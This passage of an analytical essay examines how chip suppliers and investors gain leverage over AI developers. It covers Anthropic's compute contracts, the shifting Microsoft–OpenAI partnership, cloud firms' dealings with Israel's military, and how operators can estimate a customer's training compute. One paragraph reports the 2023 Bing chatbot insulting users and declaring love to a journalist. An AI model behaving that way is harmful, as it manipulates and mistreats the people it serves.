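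Neither company has confirmed that report either. If it is right, it describes only a small part of the relationship. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips running all month would bring in about $180 million, or 6% of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay each month. SemiAnalysis and Musk could both be right if Anthropic hands back older chips and rents more of the newer ones.

### How rental prices shift bargaining power

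Either party can leave at 90 days' notice, but how much that right is worth to each depends on the market. When the going rate for the same chips is higher than Anthropic's rent, SpaceX gains by finding another tenant, and it can threaten to give notice unless Anthropic pays more. When the going rate is lower, Anthropic can use the same threat to ask for a discount. Musk acknowledged in June that the deal might be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or might end (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes the post).

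If a lease ends, the owner also loses rent while its chips stand idle, and the tenant loses the work the chips would have done until it finds replacements. That work can be worth much more than the rent. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve its customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of that compute. Losing some of its chips would lose it less than this average per dollar, because it would give up its least valuable work first. But Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had. When chips are this scarce, the tenant loses more than the owner if the lease ends.

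On 20 October Musk told SpaceX's investors that every hyperscaler and dozens of smaller companies had "hounded" SpaceX "relentlessly" for its compute. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) sets this boast beside the later price cuts. An owner with customers waiting benefits from short leases because it can re-let the chips quickly, and at a higher price if rents are rising. This supports Musk's account that the short lease term was SpaceX's idea.

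Five weeks later SpaceX was looking for someone to take the H200s. It planned to install newer Nvidia chips in 2027, so it had reason to find a customer for the old ones soon. Anthropic had also provided about a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two of the newest Blackwell chips fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. Anthropic had capacity from Microsoft starting in November and more chips from Broadcom and AMD due in 2027. SpaceX had wanted a short notice period in case it needed the chips back, which also made it easier for Anthropic to leave.

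It is too early to call this a glut. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was only bringing its prices for small customers close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Musk said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large blocks with fast networks. He sells large blocks, so he benefits if people believe this, but it is plausible because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips and inference doesn't. If he is right, cheaper chips will first help small developers and companies that only run models.

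### The long contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Most of Anthropic's other contracts protect both parties against such swings in price, at the cost of tying Anthropic down. Tom's Hardware collected the main terms from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a material breach that Amazon fails to correct |
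| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a material breach that Google fails to correct |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a material breach that Microsoft fails to correct, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 and more from 2027 | On default only |
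| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | At 90 days' notice, once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are take-or-pay, which means that Anthropic pays for the compute it uses or an agreed minimum, whichever is larger. Anthropic wrote in a draft that Reuters saw in September, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." According to the Reuters report, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, similar terms apply to Amazon, and Anthropic also owes Microsoft its minimum regardless of usage.

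Under these terms, Anthropic would owe the same amount even if demand fell or researchers found a way to get the same capability from half the chips. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and most of them can cut their spending far faster than Anthropic can. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer. The supplier gets a reliable income for years, which makes it safer to spend money on a data centre before the customer moves in.

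In return, Anthropic gets some protection, depending on when the supplier may leave the contract. A supplier that has sold it capacity until 2033 can't simply take the chips back when another customer offers more, whereas SpaceX will be able to do so from 2027. The Broadcom leases bind both sides, except in a default. The published terms for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover Anthropic's right to leave but are less clear about the suppliers' rights.

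Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also considers what would happen if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its compute. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects any of this. But it describes a real conflict of interest. Google divides its chips between cloud customers and its own AI lab, so a customer that needs more than its contract provides must ask for chips that the lab also wants.

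The three suppliers are also investors in Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi's detailed reading of the prospectus, Google and Amazon receive shares without votes, so they can't vote on which models Anthropic builds. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust is due to elect most of the board.

Suppliers have some influence over which chips Anthropic uses. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, through notes that can convert into shares, and that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to leases or to getting their equipment into service. Anthropic told investors that raising money on the stock market could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of finance.

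The companies that finance and guarantee these deals also depend on Anthropic. Under one deal, if Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would have to compensate the lenders, which could cost it up to $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia chips, because fewer companies use them. A company that has financed a large TPU cluster for Anthropic therefore has a much stronger reason to keep Anthropic in business than if it had financed Nvidia chips, which it could lease to almost any AI company.

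Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. CNA's total of at least $518 billion covers the six suppliers in the September draft: Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX (then up to $84.5 billion) and AMD. About 80% of that, everything except the SpaceX and AMD deals, was money Anthropic couldn't avoid paying. Tom's Hardware reached $782–807 billion by adding up every deal named in the October prospectus. Its total includes the enlarged SpaceX deal, deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and an estimated $125–150 billion for TPUs that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It therefore mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.

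Anthropic's own figure, from the version of 10 November, is $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases running to 2045, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports another $150–175 billion in deals without a fixed amount. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is a better measure of how tightly the contracts bind Anthropic today. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at a yearly rate. Revenue will have to keep growing for Anthropic to pay these bills and its staff.

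### Several kinds of chip, and landlords without a model

Anthropic can make its suppliers compete for its business because it can use nearly all of their chips. It runs Claude on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and it has ordered chips from AMD. Supporting several kinds of chip takes work because software tuned for one kind runs badly or not at all on another. Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building a system that assigns each job to a suitable chip, and that this lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips cannot use a vacant TPU cluster, so Anthropic's system also raises U, the term used earlier for the compute that a developer can still get elsewhere when a supplier refuses it.

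However, the system can't create spare chips, and Anthropic notes that compute bought at short notice usually costs more. Anthropic's suppliers are also less varied than they appear. Slightly more than half the value of the contracts tallied by Tom's Hardware is for TPUs, whether the contract is with Google, Broadcom or another provider. If Google fell behind in designing new TPUs, several of Anthropic's contracts would be affected at once.

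Anthropic is now trying to rent from companies that don't compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity. Forlini reports five-year rent payments of $125.2 billion, before interest, and says Anthropic expects the plan to account for a growing share of its spending on compute. Anthropic had already begun to lease sites directly. In July, the data-centre company TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

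The chips and the building that houses them can have different owners. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The new company won't train models or sell a product that competes with Claude. Musk might take chips back because he needs them for Grok or disapproves of Claude, but those reasons don't apply to this company. Its most likely reason would be that Anthropic had stopped paying rent.

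In exchange, Anthropic takes on problems that a cloud company used to handle. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that it warned investors about slow connections to the power grid, permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages. Anthropic also gives up the freedom to leave quickly, because the chip leases last five years and the Kentucky lease lasts twenty. It will owe rent on that building long after the first chips are out of date.

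## Microsoft and OpenAI: from exclusive cloud supplier to one of several

From 2019, OpenAI depended on Microsoft as its only supplier of chips and for much of its money. Anthropic has signed many contracts to avoid depending on a single supplier in this way. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019, and OpenAI now also rents chips from Microsoft's largest competitors. Microsoft was both supplier and investor, and each role gave it a different source of influence over OpenAI.

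### The bargain of 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research laboratory. Microsoft (2019) described the deal as an exclusive computing partnership. OpenAI had also worked with Google's cloud, but the terms listed by GeekWire made Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, OpenAI's only cloud provider. The companies agreed to develop supercomputers together, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology.

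OpenAI said at the time that it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It could have raised the money by building a product, but it thought this would change its focus, so it chose to license some of its technology instead. Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of Microsoft's cash might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget that none of the investment would be Azure credits.

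Microsoft also got a stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, which Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, called "significant" but short of a majority. He told Fortune that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI, but had not taken it. Microsoft later invested more, and by September 2025 it had promised $13 billion in total and paid $11.6 billion, according to the company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*.

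The agreement also restricted Microsoft. Its rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI created artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI could therefore one day withhold its best models from Microsoft, even though Microsoft could withhold chips from OpenAI.

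Microsoft had also agreed not to pursue AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in 2025 that the contract had capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, measured in FLOP. Microsoft, one of the world's largest chip owners, had thus given up the right to train the largest models on its own chips at the request of OpenAI, which owned almost none.

### The board crisis of November 2023

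On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's compute and was its largest investor, but it had no seat on the board. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend OpenAI's investors and staff pressed the board to take Altman back, but the board refused. Late on Sunday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. By Wednesday Altman was set to return as chief executive, with a mostly new board.

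Any rich company could have offered these people jobs, but Microsoft could also offer them the chips they were already using, and its licence would have let them keep working on the same models. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the people, the compute, the data and the rights to continue if OpenAI disappeared. Google had plenty of chips, but researchers who moved there would have had to leave GPT-4 behind. Microsoft's offer was so strong because it combined chips the company owned with a licence it held as an investor.

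Microsoft could also have held back money. The news site Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, and that much of the rest was to come as cloud compute. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to withhold any of it or to cut OpenAI off, but the board would have understood the risk anyway.

The employees' decision mattered most. They had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that his dismissal had put in doubt. If most of them had stayed with the board, Microsoft would have gained two executives and a few researchers, and the board could have kept its new chief executive. Microsoft's chips made it easy for staff to leave but gave Microsoft no vote on who ran OpenAI.

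Microsoft had more say in what came next. Messages disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show Altman discussing the membership of the new board with Nadella. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition regulators took an interest. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether the crisis showed that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but did not control the company.

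### OpenAI outgrows one supplier

An exclusive supplier can deny a developer other companies' chips as well as its own. As long as OpenAI had promised to use only Azure, it could not lawfully rent compute from Oracle or Google when Microsoft had too little capacity. The contract kept U, the compute OpenAI could get elsewhere, close to zero, however many chips other companies had available.

OpenAI came to need more compute than Microsoft could supply, which strained the relationship, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In June 2024 OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres, but through Microsoft, which extended Azure onto Oracle's machines. That autumn, Altman complained that a shortage of compute was delaying OpenAI's products.

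On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Microsoft published new terms the same day. It gave up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to another company. Microsoft also wrote that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI needed this approval, so exclusivity had given Microsoft considerable power over its expansion.

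Microsoft had reasons to give up exclusivity. Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he did not want Microsoft to be a host with a huge amount of its business tied to one customer. A data centre built for OpenAI could stand half empty if OpenAI's plans changed. As a shareholder, Microsoft also gained when OpenAI grew using other companies' chips, so holding OpenAI to Azure would have protected Microsoft's cloud business but hurt its investment. Microsoft also took a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, as the two companies confirmed in a joint statement.

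The right of first refusal lasted only nine months. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may make unlimited profits but also has a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's consent, and SoftBank had made part of its own investment depend on the change. After almost a year of difficult negotiations, the parties settled in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) listed the main terms:

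- Microsoft held about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.
- OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.
- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay below a compute threshold, which was well above the size of the leading systems of the time.

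OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise because Microsoft was an investor. A company that had only rented chips to OpenAI could have raised its prices or declined to renew the contract, but OpenAI would not have needed its permission.

By then OpenAI was signing contracts with most of the large suppliers. The table lists the amounts the companies announced, but some contracts run much longer than others.

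| Supplier | When | Sum | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Up to $22.4 billion | Not disclosed |
| Google | Mid-2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Oracle (part of Stargate) | July 2025 | More than $300 billion over five years | 4.5 gigawatts |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion on top of earlier contracts | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | November 2025, enlarged in February 2026 | $138 billion | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips, in the enlarged part |

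The known sums total about $710 billion, of which Microsoft accounts for 35%. OpenAI's detailed terms are harder to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI has no public prospectus. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI filed confidentially for its stock-market listing and will not list in 2026.

These contracts help to separate what a supplier gains by providing chips from what it gains by investing. Oracle and CoreWeave own many of the chips OpenAI uses, but neither is known to have received a licence to its models or a share of its revenue. SoftBank got a large stake in OpenAI by investing in it. Amazon both supplies chips and invests. It agreed to invest up to $50 billion when it enlarged its cloud contract, according to index.vn, and became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. Microsoft's licence, equity and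 revenue share therefore look like returns on its investment. Its data centres made exclusive supply possible, but OpenAI probably agreed to exclusivity because Microsoft was also funding it.

By 2026 at least one landlord was giving OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, to win it as a tenant. SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled developer of power plants and data centres, issued OpenAI warrants worth an estimated $5.5 billion. OpenAI has signed 17 leases with SB Energy for about 8 gigawatts, roughly four times the power of all the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025. *The $5.5 Billion Perk SoftBank's Data-Center Venture Offered to Land OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says SB Energy called itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI in its draft prospectus. But SB Energy had no data centre in operation, and most of the capacity is due to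 come from an unbuilt campus in Ohio. OpenAI can't train anything there yet, so the leases do little to reduce its present need for Microsoft.

### The end of exclusive sales

After October 2025, OpenAI could buy compute from anyone, but Microsoft's Azure was still the only cloud where it could sell access to its models through an API. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI could therefore train a model on Oracle's chips and still be unable to sell API access to it on Amazon's cloud.

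The February 2026 deal with Amazon tested this limit. In their joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure remained the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. This included stateless requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon. Amazon could still host services that do keep a memory, such as agents that work on a task for days. The distinction was hard to maintain, because an agent is software that calls a model repeatedly.

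Microsoft considered suing over a possible breach of contract, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership limited the company's ability to reach business customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Altman and Nadella personally negotiated a resolution.

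Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amended agreement on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now offer all its products on any cloud. The amendment also removed the AGI clause, so OpenAI can no longer end Microsoft's rights by reaching a technical milestone. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." As of early December 2026, the companies had announced no further amendment, and Microsoft no longer had any exclusive rights over OpenAI's compute or models.

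| What Microsoft had | How it changed | What is left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply of compute | Right of first refusal from January 2025, dropped in October 2025 | "Primary cloud partner", plus the $250 billion order |
| Exclusive API sales | Ended in April 2026 | Products ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
| Exclusive licence to models and products | Extended to 2032 in October 2025, non-exclusive since April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
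| Access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Due to last until 2030 or verified AGI | OpenAI is winding it down, except for what Microsoft needs to sell the products |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20% | Would have ended with verified AGI | Continues until 2030, up to a total cap that the companies haven't disclosed |
| Equity | About 27% in October 2025 | 24% at the end of September 2026 |

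Microsoft's rights to earn money from OpenAI have lasted better than its rights to restrict it. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. That was more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft did not separate cloud payments from its share of OpenAI's revenue (Infobae, 2026, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*). Even if all of it were cloud spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at this rate to spend $250 billion.

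Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. According to an analysis of Microsoft's filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft could still stop serving OpenAI, but it would breach its contract, lose much of its AI business, and damage a company it owns nearly a quarter of.

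### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's chips

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. A bank that uses GPT through Azure sends its requests to Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft bills it. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI doesn't see these requests or the answers. Microsoft decides which customers to accept, which content filters to apply and how many chips to assign. OpenAI developed the model but has no operational control of the chips that run it. The October 2025 terms also confirmed Microsoft's rights to the models' weights and to the code for running the models and fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose).

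OpenAI still chose the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests before Microsoft received the weights, which retain the effects of both. But OpenAI can't decide on its own when a model is ready for Microsoft's customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into the Bing search engine without further training. Microsoft went ahead that February, and the chatbot insulted some users and declared its love to a journalist. Microsoft could ignore the warning because it had both a licence to the model and the chips to run it.

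For years Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, but these payments ended with the April 2026 amendment. OpenAI now gets no share of revenue when a customer buys GPT from Microsoft, but it must still pay Microsoft a share when a customer buys GPT from OpenAI on Amazon's cloud, until it reaches the cap. OpenAI therefore has a reason to win customers away from Azure, although its products must normally launch there first.

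Microsoft can also adapt what it licenses. On an earnings call in April 2026, it said it was building on OpenAI's technology to improve its office assistant, Copilot, and to lower its costs, and gave faster responses in a research tool as an example. Such changes are small compared with training a new frontier model, but they show that a developer that licenses its weights gives up some control over what its system becomes, even if it keeps all its researchers.

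### How much Microsoft shaped OpenAI

One reading is that Microsoft shaped OpenAI throughout these years. OpenAI accepted commercial terms to get compute that only a very rich partner could pay for. In 2019 it hoped to avoid building products because they would change its focus, but within a few years it was mainly a product company. Until 2025 it could not add a large training cluster elsewhere without Microsoft's agreement, so Microsoft's building plans limited how large OpenAI's models could be and how soon it could train them. A developer in that position might also avoid projects its partner would dislike, and its contracts would not show those decisions.

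On the other reading, OpenAI always decided what to build. No announced term let Microsoft choose a model's data, design or training method, and no public document shows it doing so. Microsoft ran the chips and had a right to much of the research, but it still depended on OpenAI's employees to explain it. The news site The Information reported in March 2025 that Suleyman had complained angrily to OpenAI staff on a call in autumn 2024 because they had not given Microsoft documentation on how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, worked through a question.

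The second reading explains more about the models. OpenAI's turn to products is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because Google and Anthropic built similar chatbots with other chips and other investors. But Microsoft had a large effect on who could sell OpenAI's models and on OpenAI's pace. Pace matters a lot to a developer in a race, because one that has to wait a year for chips will build different systems from a competitor with the same ideas.

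Microsoft's own decisions also suggest that hosting OpenAI gave it little say over OpenAI's models. Microsoft negotiated the freedom to train its own models, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes it using them to compete directly with OpenAI by June 2026. The first customers for Microsoft's models included the advertising group WPP and the picture agency Shutterstock.

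## When a cloud company cuts off a customer: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Israeli government

Microsoft would have hurt itself badly by cutting off OpenAI, but in September 2025 it did cut off some services to another customer, Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Google and Amazon also serve the Israeli government, under a contract that reportedly forbids them from doing the same. Both cases concern stored data and ready-made AI services more than the training of new models, but they raise the same questions of what an operator can see and when it can refuse service.

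### How Microsoft learned of the surveillance

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, began storing intercepted calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022, according to an investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that the unit had concluded its own infrastructure couldn't hold the calls of a whole population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

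Microsoft had already investigated the military's use of its technology that year. It interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and reported in May that it had found no breach of its terms and no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But neither caveat covered the phone calls, which were on Microsoft's own cloud. After the Guardian published its findings on 6 August, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed information from the first review, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

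Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and emails, but did not open the ministry's files. They found that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that this supported parts of the Guardian's account. He also thanked the newspaper in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, because its outside sources had information that "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

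By Smith's account, Microsoft didn't look at the stored data because it had promised customers it wouldn't, whether or not its engineers could have. Without looking, a cloud company can measure how much data a customer stores but can't tell whether it is phone calls or tax records. Microsoft had the storage figures all along but could learn little from them until the Guardian's sources explained what the storage was for.

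On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It did not publish a list of them or name the unit. The Guardian's report, which the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, identified it as Unit 8200. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other services and to protect Israel against cyberattacks.

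The final report came in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft promised to vet national-security contracts more carefully before signing, review sensitive ones as circumstances change, and give employees a new way to report concerns. It is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. The Decoder objected in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* that nobody had examined the contents of the data, and that the summary did not mention staff departures at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

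### Where the data went

The military moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre soon after the Guardian's article, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, CBS News reported. Neither Amazon nor the military answered the Guardian's questions, and Microsoft's final summary cites only press reports of a planned move to a competitor.

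Moving the data would not have been hard. Copying 8,000 terabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes about a week, and seven weeks passed between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed everything up and that the cut-off did no damage to operations. They had an incentive to say this even if it was false, but it is plausible. Microsoft ended its part in the programme, and the unit may have had to rebuild some of its tools elsewhere, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped.

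Microsoft could have acted on the day the article appeared, but it would have been cutting off a government based only on a newspaper report. Investigating first gives a customer time to leave. That time is less useful to a customer that needs tens of thousands of connected chips, because it can copy its files in a week but may still wait months for a new cluster.

Berger welcomes private companies as a check on surveillance because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. But he asks where a company should stop, since if Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, it might also have to worry about an intelligence unit's use of Word and Excel. He also says security agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about relying on foreign AI companies and stressed that Israel needed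 independent data centres. Export controls gave China a similar reason to build its own chips.

### The terms of Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. The contract is confidential, but the Guardian obtained leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a final version of the contract, and +972 reported on them. According to the documents, Google and Amazon would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they restricted Israel's use of their products, even if that use violated their terms of service. The government may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

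Israeli officials drafted these terms because they feared that foreign courts, or pressure from employees and shareholders, might lead the companies to stop serving Israel. They also wanted a warning if a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must reportedly pay Israel a sum that encodes the telephone code of the country whose court gave the order. The sum is 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39).

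Google knew before it signed the contract that it would have little control over how Israel used its cloud. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a warning in an internal report from early 2021 that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not limit what the government moved onto the cloud. A consultancy that Google had hired recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google went ahead. It estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to Israeli companies. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

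Nimbus limits what Google's own managers can know. The internal documents describe a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company.

In response to these reports, Google said it had been "very clear" about the contract and the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern it. It has also said that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept (2024) had found that the contract is governed by an "adjusted" policy drafted jointly by Google and the Israeli government, and the internal reports forecast unclassified work from the defence ministry and the Shin Bet security service. Google would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said that it respects customers' privacy and has no visibility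 into their workloads. Both companies denied evading lawful court orders, and neither would say whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless, but confirmed that both have "stringent contractual obligations".

Cloud companies normally reserve the right to cut off a customer, but if the leaked terms are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up that right in their contract with the Israeli government. They could still disconnect the government, but they would have to pay for the breach, and according to Google's internal report any dispute would fall under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction. Musk, by contrast, claimed a right to reclaim chips from Anthropic.

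Google and Amazon had a commercial reason to agree, since accepting the terms was reportedly part of why they beat Microsoft to the contract. Microsoft kept its standard terms with the ministry and so could enforce them in 2025, but by then the ministry could turn to a supplier that had given up that right. Customers who expect trouble over their conduct will care most about having a supplier give up that right, so competition between cloud companies tends to remove the power to deny service in the cases where a company might most want to use it.

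The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* describes a further Guardian investigation, from November 2026, which found that the military had put the photos on Amazon's cloud early in the war to use Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service. The military department responsible reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. Amazon again said that it had no visibility into workloads. It may not have been able to see the files themselves, but if the report is right, the customer had told it about the project. The digital-rights group EFF wrote in April 2026 that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, and that Google had repeatedly promised answers without taking meaningful action.

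### What an operator can know about a customer's work

An operator knows who pays the bill, but the payer may be a reseller or a shell company rather than the real user. The operator counts the chip-hours it bills for, and it can also measure the power the chips draw and the data that flows between them and to the internet.

A cloud company can work out from a customer's bill the most compute the customer could have used for training. If the customer rents N chips for T seconds and each can do r FLOP a second, the total cannot exceed N × T × r. For 5,000 H100s over 30 days, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' full rated speed, or 4 × 10²⁴ at the 30% that real training achieves. The second figure is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the company can be fairly confident that the customer has not crossed it. But if a customer rented the same number of chips from each of four companies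 and managed to train across all four at the same efficiency, the total would reach 1.5 × 10²⁵, and no single company would have the records to notice.

A cloud operator can't tell training from inference by the bill alone. Besides the internet traffic that Heim and colleagues pointed to, it can look at power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, so their power draw rises and falls together, whereas the power used for inference varies with user demand from hour to hour.

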